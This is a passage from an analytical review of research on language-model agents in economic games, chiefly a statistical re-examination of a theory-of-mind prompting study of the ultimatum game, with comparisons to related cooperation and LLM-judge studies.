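Ma, of the University of Texas at Austin, compared models with people in dictator games and found that assigning a model a human-like identity was not enough to produce human-like behaviour. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions with a firmer basis in psychology, drawn from the Dark Factor of Personality, which measures how far someone puts their own interests first at other people's expense. Its five profiles ranged from a person who rarely harms others to one who ruthlessly pursues personal gain.

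Ferraz and colleagues gave these profiles to 17 open-source models in an ultimatum game over €40. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8. Responders always faced the €8 offer. Each model played each role 1,000 times per profile at each of two randomness settings, and wrote its decision before its justification. Ferraz and colleagues compared the results with data that Hilbig and Thielmann had collected from 4,166 people, who played the same game and filled in the personality scale.

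As responders, the models accepted the €8 offer 80.0% of the time and people 81.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the least selfish group of people to the most selfish, while among models it rose from 69% at the lowest level of selfishness to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75% at the highest.

The paper is inconsistent about the human result. Its introduction describes selfish people as more willing to accept unfair offers, but the odds ratio of 0.40 and the later discussion indicate that they refuse them more often. The models' results, which rise and then fall, resemble neither pattern.

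Five models accepted every unfair offer at every level, while one accepted only about 20%, so the 80% acceptance rate does not describe the typical model. Pooling such models can produce a human-looking average even if no single model behaves like a human population, in which some people refuse and others accept.

Proposers followed the human pattern more closely but exaggerated it. The share of equal offers fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish, compared with a fall from 90% to 34% among people. Across all levels, 49% of the models' offers were equal, compared with 81% of people's, but this difference is weak evidence of how models behave by default. Ferraz and colleagues assigned the five profiles equally often, whereas most people must have scored low on selfishness, because their average was close to the least selfish group's 90%.

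Ferraz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on a smaller scale and found their behavior more extreme. As proposers, both models always offered half at the two least selfish levels and never offered half at the other three. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every unfair offer.

This matters for Yadav and colleagues' disposition norms, under which a greedy proposer should claim at least 70%. A model that always kept €32 of the €40 would satisfy that norm every time, whereas about a third of the most selfish people in the human data offered an equal split. The comparison is rough because the personality scale differs from an instruction to be greedy, but a model can evidently fit its assigned disposition better than people with that disposition do.

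Ferraz and colleagues then made the profiles more explicit for five of the models, for example by telling selfish responders that €8 is better than €0. Under the original wording, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance in these five models averaged −0.29, close to the −0.31 in the human data. The stronger wording raised it to +0.46. It made the responders act out their roles more consistently, but every model's acceptance rates moved further from the human ones. A theory-of-mind prompt that repeats an agent's role could have the same effect.

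### Does reasoning make models less generous?

A theory-of-mind prompt also makes a model reason more before it decides. If any extra reasoning changes how generous models are, researchers could easily mistake this change for an effect of thinking about other minds. Most of the evidence on this comes from cooperation games rather than bargaining games.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. With c as an agent's own contribution and N as the number of members, the payoff from this stage is:

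payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

If all seven agents share a pool, each contributed token adds 1.6 tokens to the group's earnings but returns only about 0.23 to the agent who contributed it. So selfish agents contribute nothing, although all seven would earn more if they all contributed.

Agents could also choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either rewarded another member with one token or punished that member by taking away three. If nobody used sanctions, each member would earn 52 tokens per round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

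Reasoning models, which training has taught to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than other models.

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 |
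| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

In runs with o1-mini, 69% of agents contributed five tokens or fewer, compared with none in runs with the four ordinary models. People contribute nearly everything in this game, so the less generous models are also less humanlike.

The table does not establish that reasoning itself reduces cooperation, because the two groups of models also differ in many other ways. The only comparison within a single model found the opposite, with o3-mini contributing more at higher reasoning effort. That comparison is also weak, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at high effort only once, as they did o1-preview.

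Which model is most humanlike also depends on which behavior is compared. Llama 3.3 contributed about as much as people but almost never punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded. At high effort, o3-mini came closest to people in its balance of punishments and rewards. It earned only 37 tokens per round, fewer than if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone, presumably because the punishments destroyed so many tokens.

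*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) supports the broad finding. In its six games, some about cooperating and others about paying to punish someone, reasoning models cooperated less and punished less. The punishment result is relevant to the ultimatum game because a responder who refuses $2 is paying $2 to punish the proposer. If reasoning makes models less willing to punish, it should make responders accept more low offers, which would take them further from the human fairness norm.

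More recent comparisons are less clear-cut. Affonso's 25 models include two that played both with and without extended thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Each figure comes from more than 500 trials, and both differences are within the margin of error. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than the standard V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. These comparisons isolate reasoning better than comparing different model families, though the standard versions also produced some visible text when they decided. The results therefore show little effect from additional thinking but can't rule out an effect from reasoning itself.

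The developer mattered far more. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These opposite trends suggest that better reasoning does not make models selfish in general.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, also found no overall decline in cooperation. They had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time. Three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time.

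Although these averages are similar, the newer models responded strongly to their partner, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous one and 18% with an exploitative one. In a control game where cooperating is always the most profitable choice, they always cooperated, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time. A model that looks generous in one game may therefore have misunderstood the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in training and size as well as in reasoning. In the main runs, they also asked only the newer models to explain every decision.

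A single model's behaviour can differ between studies even more than these generations differ from each other. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with explicit reasoning switched off. In Affonso's ten cooperation games, it cooperated 20% of the time, and more often after the other player had defected than after that player had cooperated. Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters and kept changing their order, so the model may have had trouble keeping track of them. A figure for how generous Llama 3.3 is "by default" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact game and prompt.

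How often a model cooperates also doesn't reliably predict how it bargains. In Affonso's matches between models, models demanded between 32% and 51% of the money, regardless of how often they cooperated elsewhere. A prompt that made a model more cooperative in a public goods game might therefore not change its offers in an ultimatum game. To separate the effect of thinking about minds from that of reasoning in general, researchers need to test theory-of-mind prompts and general reasoning prompts on the same models in the same bargaining game. Yadav and colleagues made this comparison possible by including a step-by-step prompt alongside their theory-of-mind prompts.

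## Whether the reported gains survive re-analysis

According to Singapore Management University, where Yadav and colleagues work, their ultimatum game study concluded that fair beliefs paired with theory-of-mind reasoning offer the best path to human-aligned outcomes. Yadav and colleagues did not test that pairing. Their regression adds separate effects for the model, the prompt and each player's disposition, so it can't show whether a prompt helps fair agents in particular. Fair agents also had almost no room to improve. When fair proposers met fair responders without any reasoning, each of the six language models in the experiment split its ten-game total of $100 exactly in half.

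The broader claim is that theory-of-mind prompts bring agents closer to the norms for their dispositions. When tested against figures in the paper's appendices, this claim holds up poorly for opening offers and somewhat better for accepted ones.

### Compared with no reasoning at all

Yadav and colleagues compared every condition with the step-by-step prompt. Opening offers were 16 cents closer to the disposition norm with first-order reasoning than with that prompt, but they were also 14 cents closer with no reasoning at all. Subtracting the no-reasoning coefficient from each prompt's coefficient gives that prompt's effect relative to no reasoning. For first-order reasoning, the gain is 2 cents in a $10 game.

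| Prompt | Opening offers | Accepted offers | Refused offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 14 worse | 26 better | 39 better |
| Zero-order | 2 worse | 43 better | 43 better |
| First-order | 2 better | 29 better | 24 better |
| Combined | No difference | 51 better | 18 better |

For opening and accepted offers, "better" means closer to the norm. For refused offers, it means further from the norm, because a responder should refuse only offers that are far from what he wants.

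The theory-of-mind prompt barely improved opening offers. It seemed to help because it was compared with a step-by-step prompt that made them worse. In the games between fair agents, for instance, one model's proposers kept $54.50 of the $100 with the step-by-step prompt and another's kept $52, whereas both split the money evenly without reasoning.

The combined prompt's gain of 51 cents on accepted offers is more substantial. About half of it also appears with the step-by-step prompt, so at most about 25 cents can come from thinking about minds specifically. Yadav and colleagues credit the improvement to the responder's decisions, but both players always received the same kind of prompt. The accepted split also depends on what the proposer offers, so nobody can tell whose behaviour improved without games in which only one player reasons.

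### Ten games from the same cell

The experiment had 270 cells, one for each combination of model, prompt and pair of dispositions, with ten games in each. The original regression treated all 2,700 games as independent evidence. But games in the same cell use the same model and instructions, and they often end the same way. If ten games between fair agents all end immediately with $5 for each agent, the last nine add very little evidence to the first.

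Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of games per cell, and ρ is the correlation between games in the same cell after allowing for the general effects of model, prompt and disposition. Ten games count as ten independent games if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so ten games carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large as those from the ordinary regression.

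Yadav and colleagues checked for this by refitting their regressions as mixed-effects models, which let each cell have its own random shift up or down. A comparison between two prompts then depends mainly on how much results vary among the 54 cells that used each prompt, and much less on the 540 games.

The step-by-step prompt is compared with another condition twelve times across the three outcomes. Eight of these comparisons were statistically significant in the ordinary regression, but only one of those eight remains significant in the re-analysis. It is the first-order prompt's 16-cent advantage on opening offers, whose p-value rose from below 0.01 to below 0.05. One result at that level is weak evidence when there are twelve comparisons. If no condition had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. This is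 only a rough guide, because the comparisons all share the step-by-step prompt and so are not independent.

The surviving result is also not evidence that first-order reasoning beats no reasoning. In the mixed-effects model, the first-order coefficient (16.4 cents) is significant at the 5% level and the no-reasoning coefficient (14.0 cents) is not, which implies a standard error of about 7 to 8 cents. The two coefficients differ by only 2.4 cents, about a third of a standard error.

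The combined prompt's advantage over no reasoning on accepted offers is harder to dismiss, because it shrinks only slightly, from 51 cents to 48. Yadav and colleagues don't report a direct test of this difference, but its standard error can be roughly estimated from the other coefficients. Greedy proposers raised the deviation of accepted offers by 37 cents, which was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. After adjusting for the smaller number of cells per prompt, this suggests a standard error of very roughly 19 to 25 cents. The 48-cent gap would then be about two to two and a half standard errors, close to the conventional significance threshold before any correction for multiple comparisons. This is the most promising result in the experiment, but a larger study could easily overturn it.

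Some of the ordinary regression's other results depended on a minority of cells. In that regression, responders without reasoning were 39 cents behind those with the step-by-step prompt in the offers they refused, but the gap shrank to 5 cents in the mixed-effects model. This is probably because cells with many refusals supply much of the data, so a few pairings with unusually many refusals could dominate the ordinary regression.

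The mixed-effects check may be too strict in one respect. Yadav and colleagues tried each prompt on the same 54 combinations of model and dispositions. If Llama 3.1 plays selfless proposers oddly under every prompt, their mixed-effects model counts the oddity as noise. Comparing prompts within each combination would cancel it out and might detect smaller effects. The check is lenient in another respect, because it assumes that a prompt affects all six language models equally. The lost significance therefore means that the experiment can't establish most of the prompt effects, not that they are zero.

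The effects of assigned dispositions mostly survived re-analysis. All six coefficients for the proposer's disposition remained significant, as did both coefficients for selfless responders. Greedy responders, however, no longer differed significantly from fair ones in what they refused. Yadav and colleagues conclude that disposition influences alignment far more than the reasoning method does, but some of that influence comes from how they set the norms.

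### Norms that cannot all be met

A greedy proposer should open by claiming at least $7, and a greedy responder should accept no less than $6. No split of $10 allows both. Only three of the nine pairings of dispositions permit an opening offer that fits both players' norms: greedy with selfless, fair with fair, and selfless with greedy. In the other six, the proposer has to abandon the opening position or the responder has to accept an amount that breaks his norm.

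A selfless proposer who follows the norm offers at least $7, while a fair responder should accept $5. If they agree immediately, the responder is scored as deviating by at least $2, even though the proposer followed the norm. Selfless proposers have the largest effect on accepted offers in the regression, about $1.36 more deviation than fair ones, but this effect is robust partly because the norms themselves create the deviation.

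The scoring of refusals is also a problem because an early refusal may not be punishment. Yadav and colleagues describe a refusal as punishment for breaking a norm and base their expectations partly on experiments with the one-round game, but in their five-round version a responder who refuses early loses only time. A responder who turns down $2 in round one may just be haggling, which a person with no concern for fairness would also do.

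The refusal score also ignores whether the offer was too high or too low. In one of the printed transcripts, a selfless proposer offers all $10 to a fair responder played by GPT-4o-mini, which refuses. The deviation is $5, the same as for refusing an offer of $0. Because larger deviations count as better for refusals, both refusals get the highest score a fair responder can achieve.

Yadav and colleagues tested how much the norms matter by relaxing the ones for fair agents. A fair proposer could now claim anything between 30% and 70% instead of exactly half, and a fair responder could accept between 40% and 60%. Fair proposers then fell from first place to last, behind selfless and greedy proposers, even though a wider range is easier to meet and should have made them look better, or at least no worse.

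The coefficients for greedy and selfless proposers both fell by 1.827. The regression compares these groups with fair proposers, and only the fair norm had changed, so the likeliest explanation is that the average deviation of fair proposers rose by $1.83. Widening a range can't increase an offer's distance from it. But an equal split is exactly $2 from either end of the new range, so I infer from the published figures that the code may have measured each offer's distance from the edge even when the offer was inside the range. Yadav and colleagues suggest instead that agents without reasoning are worse at playing the fair role and so benefit more from a relaxed standard. That might change the order of the prompts, but it can't make fair proposers as a group look worse.

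In the same check, the no-reasoning condition does better than all three theory-of-mind prompts on opening offers. If the scoring was faulty, this result is as unreliable as the new ranking of dispositions and shouldn't count against the prompts.

The ranking on refusals can change without a coding error. Fair responders' scores fell by about 97 cents, which put them behind greedy responders, even though their behaviour had not changed. The drop came from widening their range, which moved its edge a dollar closer to the offers they were refusing.

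### The corrected analysis of strategies

Yadav and colleagues have since corrected the paper's analysis of strategies as well. With each offer or decision, agents chose a strategy label from a menu, such as "propose greedily" or "reject a fair offer". Errors in the code produced two findings reported in the conference proceedings version. The first was that greedy proposers came closer to the human norm when they chose strategies that contradicted their disposition. The second was that agents failed to match the norms when their disposition called for refusing fair offers.

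The most serious error was that the analysis treated combinations of disposition and strategy that never occurred as perfect agreement with the norm. For example, no greedy agent had labelled an opening offer generous, but the software returned an average deviation of zero for that combination, with no uncertainty. The unused strategy therefore appeared to differ from the ones greedy agents had used, with very high statistical significance. The original figure also compared pairs of strategies that both suited the disposition, such as greedy and very greedy, so one of them had to appear as a departure from it. Finally, the code gave non-zero deviations to offers inside the expected range, such as when a greedy agent kept $8.

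After the correction, agents usually choose strategies that fit their roles. Fair proposers opened with a fair strategy in 848 of 900 games, greedy ones with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899, and selfless ones with a generous strategy in 740 of 899. Agents now also deviate less from their norms when they choose a fitting strategy. The reverse holds for selfless responders, who came closer to their norm when they said they were accepting a fair offer than when they called it unfavourable. This may be because the menu did not specify for whom an offer was unfavourable.

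The corrected relationship is nearly true by definition. The label describes the offer, so a greedy proposer that says it is proposing fairly has usually offered about $5, which is $2 below the $7 norm. The useful result is how often agents chose strategies that suited them, because it rules out the earlier explanation that greedy agents did better by ignoring their instructions.

Yadav and colleagues state that the correction does not affect the main regressions, which used separate code, but their figures leave some doubt. In the corrected analysis, the three openings that greedy proposers labelled fair deviated by $1.93 more than those labelled greedy and by $2.00 more than those labelled very greedy. If those three were equal splits, they deviated by $2, and the greedy proposers' other openings deviated by 7 cents or less on average. In the main regression, however, greedy proposers deviated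 by 62 cents more than fair ones. These results are hard to reconcile unless the main regression also penalized greedy proposers for claiming more than the minimum. Three of the six sample transcripts also have deviation scores $1 higher than the published norms imply. In one, a selfless proposer who keeps $8 has a deviation score of $6, although $8 is only $5 above the $3 limit.

Only rerunning the code can show whether the main regression penalized offers inside the range. If it did, a theory-of-mind prompt that led greedy proposers to open at $7 instead of $9 would have counted as an improvement, even though both openings satisfy the norm. Such changes could account for part of the one prompt effect that survived the mixed-effects model.

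### Four newer models

The small follow-up on newer models used Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 nano. It covers only greedy and selfless proposers, and compares only the combined prompt against no reasoning, with ten games per condition. The main regression lacks this comparison, but the samples are too small for firm conclusions about any single cell. The table shows how much the proposer kept per completed deal, first without reasoning and then with the combined prompt.

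| Proposer and responder | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, fair | $5.00 → $5.10 | $5.00 → $5.00 | $5.00 → $5.00 | $7.40 → $5.60 |
| Greedy, greedy | $5.00 → $4.90 | $4.70 → $4.80 | $5.00 → $5.00 | $8.25 → $6.63 |
| Greedy, selfless | $8.50 → $5.50 | $8.00 → $5.80 | $9.00 → $8.90 | $6.67 → $7.80 |
| Selfless, fair | $1.70 → $3.60 | $3.11 → $3.50 | $0 → $3.00 | $6.00 → $2.83 |
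| Selfless, greedy | $0 → $2.20 | $0.70 → $2.10 | $0 → $0 | $10.00 → $3.25 |
| Selfless, selfless | $5.40 → $5.00 | $1.63 → $3.90 | $0 → $4.25 | $1.80 → $1.22 |

The combined prompt changed the proposer's share by at least $1 in 13 of the 24 cells. Eleven of those changes brought the split closer to equal, and ten made the proposer act less in line with its role, with greedy proposers keeping less or selfless ones keeping more. The three changes that did not weaken the role all came from GPT-5.4 nano. These changes therefore usually moved the models closer to the fairness norm but further from the disposition norm.

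Final shares are an imperfect measure of the proposer's role, because the disposition norm applies to its opening offer. But selfless proposers show the same pattern in their opening offers. Without reasoning, Gemini's opening offers deviated from the norm by an average of $0.30 against fair responders and zero against greedy and selfless ones. With the combined prompt, those averages rose to $1.10, $1.40 and $1.90, respectively. GPT-5.2's average deviation rose from zero to $1.00 against greedy responders and to $1.40 against selfless ones, while Claude's stayed at zero throughout. GPT-5.4 nano's fell from between $1.40 and $3.50 without reasoning to zero with the combined prompt.

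It is not always obvious which player caused a change. With the combined prompt, Gemini's greedy proposers kept $5.50 against selfless responders instead of $8.50, yet they still opened at $7 or more. The games lasted 3.7 rounds on average instead of 1.4, and every offer the responders refused was one a selfless responder should accept. The responders had apparently started to haggle, and the proposers gave way.

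The combined prompt helped Claude's selfless proposers most. Without reasoning, they offered all $10 to fair responders, who kept refusing and accepted only after 4.6 rounds on average. With the combined prompt, they eventually kept about $3, and the games ended in 2.6 rounds. Thinking about the other player may have helped them recognize that a fair responder's goal was not to get everything. The accepted offers' distance from an even split also fell from $5 to $2. The scoring rules credit the responder for this, although the proposer changed its offer. The combined prompt's advantage on accepted offers in the main experiment could also come from proposers changing their offers.

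The combined prompt helped less when both of Claude's players were selfless. Without reasoning, the responder turned down $10 four times in every game and accepted it in the last round. With the combined prompt, the split was much more even, but two of the ten games ended without a deal.

Only GPT-5.4 nano had much trouble reaching agreement, and the combined prompt raised its completed deals from 38 of 60 to 47. In three games without reasoning, its selfless proposer ended up with all $10 and its greedy responder accepted nothing, which looks more like a mix-up over who gets which share than a bargaining style. Any structured reasoning might help a model that makes this mistake, and the experiment had no step-by-step condition for comparison.

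### Did greedy agents abandon their role?

Yadav and colleagues think these models are reluctant to be greedy or selfless, probably because later training taught them to be cooperative. For greedy agents, they cite the nearly equal splits in the first two rows of the table, and write that Claude proposed an even split in all four of its conditions in those rows. But those splits were the final results of the games. Every greedy proposer in the follow-up had an average opening deviation of zero, so they all began by claiming at least $7.

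In the five-round games between Claude's greedy proposers and fair responders, the refused offers averaged $2.50 below the responder's $5 norm. The proposers must therefore have claimed an average of $7.50 through four refusals, and they conceded only when another refusal would have left both players with nothing. The games without reasoning went the same way against greedy responders.

A greedy person could reasonably bargain like this. The proposer's instructions are to maximize its share and to consider its payoff if the other player refuses. Yadav and colleagues make a similar comparison for the original six models, describing greedy proposers as falling short because they settled at 60% to 64% of the money on average. But the 70% norm was for opening offers, so a lower final settlement doesn't show that the proposer stopped being greedy.

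Cooperative training could still influence how much these models concede, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they had no models without such training for comparison. Varying the number of rounds would help separate the explanations. A proposer that concedes because of the deadline should hold out longer in a ten-round game, while one averse to greedy offers should concede in about the same round regardless of the game's length.

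### Instructions that pull against the role

Selfless proposers may drift toward keeping more because their prompt gives them incompatible aims, which is a simpler explanation than training. Every proposer receives an instruction to maximize its share, but a selfless proposer's prompt also describes it as willing to give everything to others and requires it to act consistently with that disposition. In one transcript, Llama 3.1 writes that its primary goal is to maximize its share, then tries to reconcile this with being selfless.

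All the reasoning prompts begin with "To achieve your goal", and the zero-order and combined prompts also ask what the agent desires. The no-reasoning baseline doesn't include this reminder of the goal. A selfless proposer that keeps more money after the combined prompt may be responding to the reminder rather than to inferences about the other player. Researchers could test this by removing the instruction to maximize, or by giving the baseline the same reminder without the questions about minds.

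Yadav and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by having Gemini 1.5 Flash paraphrase the system prompts for GPT-4o's greedy proposers. Average deviation scores changed by at most 10 cents, which they consider very stable, and they conclude that the misalignment comes from the model's training rather than the phrasing. But the paraphrases kept the main instructions, so the test couldn't detect a problem with the content of those instructions. It also didn't include selfless proposers.

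Ten cents is also large compared with the effects of the theory-of-mind prompts on opening offers, which are about 2 cents relative to no reasoning. The proposer's payout was less stable than its deviation score. Against selfless responders, greedy proposers earned an average of 62 cents more per game over ten games with the new wording.

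## Whether decisions match the stated reasoning

Yadav and colleagues also claim that theory-of-mind reasoning makes decisions more consistent. A decision could be consistent with the reasoning the model has just written, with its assigned disposition, or with what it decides when researchers repeat the game. A model can be consistent in one of these ways without being consistent in the others.

In two of the printed transcripts, Llama 3.1 made an offer that didn't suit its assigned disposition. Under the combined prompt, it played a fair proposer and wrote that it would take more than the other player while still reflecting its fair nature. It then claimed $7, which followed from that reasoning. Under the step-by-step prompt, it played a selfless proposer and concluded that each player should get $5, but in the next line it contradicted this by proposing $8 for itself and $2 for the responder.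 Yadav and colleagues chose these transcripts for their high deviation scores, so the transcripts can't show how common such failures are.

### The ratings of 162 turns

To check the reasoning more systematically, Yadav and colleagues sampled 162 turns played by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. They took two turns for each combination of model, theory-of-mind prompt and pair of dispositions, each from a different game. Three co-authors, all engineers, rated every turn independently, and GPT-4o also rated them as an automated judge. For each turn, the raters answered yes or no to whether the player's choice fitted its reasoning and whether its reasoning fitted its disposition.

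The table shows how well the three people agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Question | All prompts | Zero-order | First-order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proposal fit the reasoning? | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Does the acceptance or refusal fit the reasoning? | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Does the proposer's reasoning fit its disposition? | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
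| Does the responder's reasoning fit its disposition? | 0.38 | 0.70 | −0.19 | 0.58 |

Human raters usually agreed on whether a choice followed from the reasoning, but they agreed much less on whether the reasoning suited a greedy, fair or selfless character. Their agreement about character was below chance for responders given the first-order prompt. The character ratings are therefore weak evidence, especially for that prompt.

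First-order reasoning also received the lowest consistency scores from both the people and the judge. Yadav and colleagues think this is because an agent that describes only the other player never states its own aims. A selfless responder might write that the proposer seems to want an equal deal, and then accept. This follows the prompt but gives the raters nothing to compare with the responder's disposition. The low scores may therefore reflect the prompt's questions more than the quality of the reasoning. First-order proposers still made opening offers about as close to their disposition norms as any other proposers did, so an agent can evidently act on its disposition without describing it.

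The zero-order prompt has the opposite advantage, because an agent that restates its assigned disposition is easy to rate as consistent.

The raters saw only turns from the three theory-of-mind conditions. The no-reasoning games had no written reasoning to rate, but the step-by-step games did. The ratings allow a comparison of the theory-of-mind prompts with one another, but they don't show whether those prompts make decisions match the stated reasoning more closely than an ordinary instruction to think step by step does.

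The paper also doesn't clearly identify the most consistent model. Its abstract names Llama 3.3, but its discussion of the ratings gives GPT-4o the highest scores.

### Where the GPT-4o judge differed from people

The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.52 on whether proposals fitted the reasoning, but at only 0.03 on whether responders' reasoning fitted their dispositions. The judge still agreed with the majority of human raters about 75% of the time on the second question, but two raters who both approve most turns will often agree by chance.

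A judge can agree with people on most turns and still have a low correlation with their ratings. For Llama 3.3's proposals, the judge agreed with the human majority on 96% of turns, yet the correlation was −0.08, because nearly every proposal passed and the correlation depended on a couple of exceptions. The judge's errors about responders' dispositions are more worrying because they ran in one direction. In all 26 cases where the judge opposed a two-to-one majority, it approved reasoning that the majority had marked inconsistent.

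Yadav and colleagues examined 88 disagreements between the judge and the people, 70 of them about dispositions. (A separate breakdown by model implies 122 disagreements, so the number is uncertain.) The judge tended to reward valid actions even when the reasoning was incoherent. For example, some selfless proposers went in circles trying to reconcile their disposition with the instruction to maximize their share. People marked this reasoning down, but the judge approved it as long as the final offer was allowed. The judge also approved selfless responders who justified accepting an offer entirely by the proposer's intentions and never mentioned their own.

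The ratings don't suggest that GPT-4o, which was both the judge and one of the models under review, favoured its own reasoning. It rejected GPT-4o's proposer reasoning in 17 ratings where exactly two of the three people had approved it, compared with three such ratings for the other two models combined.

Hiding the final decision from the judge while it rates the disposition would be a simple way to reduce the bias. More detailed scoring instructions might also help. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a definition of each personality trait and criteria for every score from 1 to 5. On 200 responses, its score matched the median human score exactly 64% of the time and was within one point 98.5% of the time. That task was probably easier, since the human raters agreed closely with one another and the judge was scoring the trait a decision expressed, not the coherence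 of an argument.

### From reasoning to conclusion to action

A model can draw a conclusion that its reasoning doesn't support, or reach a conclusion and then do something else. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these failures using Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can estimate a hand's strength and compare the model's choice with a fixed rule.

Models almost always carried out the decision they had stated. When they had to write their decision on a labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it 0.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 1.8% and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. Using a program to infer the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise", gave rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, but the program frequently picked the wrong action because reasoning often mentions several before settling on one.

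The conclusions were less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and wrote that it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. Its own rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the required chance by more than five percentage points, but it only called (matched the bet), explaining that the hand was marginal. Haiku misapplied its rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and all but one of these errors were too cautious. In a follow-up, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

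When Llama 3.1 jumped from $5 to $8, it failed to carry out its stated conclusion, which Wang found to be rare in these newer models. If bargaining resembles poker in this respect, conclusions that the reasoning doesn't support are the bigger concern. Asking only whether the proposal fits the reasoning doesn't distinguish between these two problems. Caution could also make a proposer look fairer than its reasoning justifies. An agent might write that it wants as much money as possible and that the responder would take $3, then offer $5 to be safe.

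Researchers could test whether offers match the stated reasoning by having proposers write, on separate lines, the lowest offer they expect the responder to accept, their own aim and their intended offer. They could then check each step, as Wang did. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in its games made poor use even of accurate internal beliefs, which is another reason to check each step.

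### Whether role-playing agents act as they say

The trust game offers a close comparison with the zero-order prompt. One player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples this amount, and the partner decides how much to return. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how characteristics such as age or openness would affect trust in this game. Each model then played 50 characters, stating its belief, desire and intention before each decision about an amount.

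The models' predictions only partly matched their own play. The median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.40 for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B. When the researchers added each model's own predictions to its role-playing prompt, the correlation rose to 0.80 for Llama 70B and 1.00 for Llama 8B, but fell to about zero for Gemma. When they slightly altered the predictions first, behaviour matched the altered predictions poorly in all three models, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08 respectively.

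Writing down a belief may therefore make some models more consistent, mainly when they already hold it. The correlations are rather crude, however, because some characteristics have very few values. If a characteristic has only two, such as whether someone is a US citizen, its correlation can only be 1 or −1. The study also had no condition in which the models played without stating their mental states, so we can't tell whether stating them helped.

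In a separate test over several rounds, models predicted how much they would send, and their errors generally grew the further ahead they predicted. Likewise, a proposer's stated intention in round one of an ultimatum game may poorly predict what it does in round five.

Questionnaire answers are an even weaker guide to behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks measuring behaviours such as risk-taking and honesty. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that human studies predict, compared with 50% by chance. Assigning a model an agreeable character greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

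Assigned dispositions did strongly affect offers in Yadav and colleagues' ultimatum games, and an instruction to be greedy bears much more directly on dividing $10 than an instruction to be agreeable does on a moral dilemma. But a model's ability to describe itself in character is poor evidence that it will act that way.

Yang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using only decisions that had been shown to correlate with people's questionnaire answers, though even in people these correlations were only 0.21 to 0.54. They then measured the average squared difference between questionnaire scores and decision scores on five personality traits. The gap was 0.445 for people, 0.849 for Qwen3 32B and 1.541 for a much larger Qwen3 reasoning model. It was just 0.189 for the smallest Qwen3 model, but only because that model scored near the middle of the scale on everything, which can make a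 model with no discernible character look very consistent.

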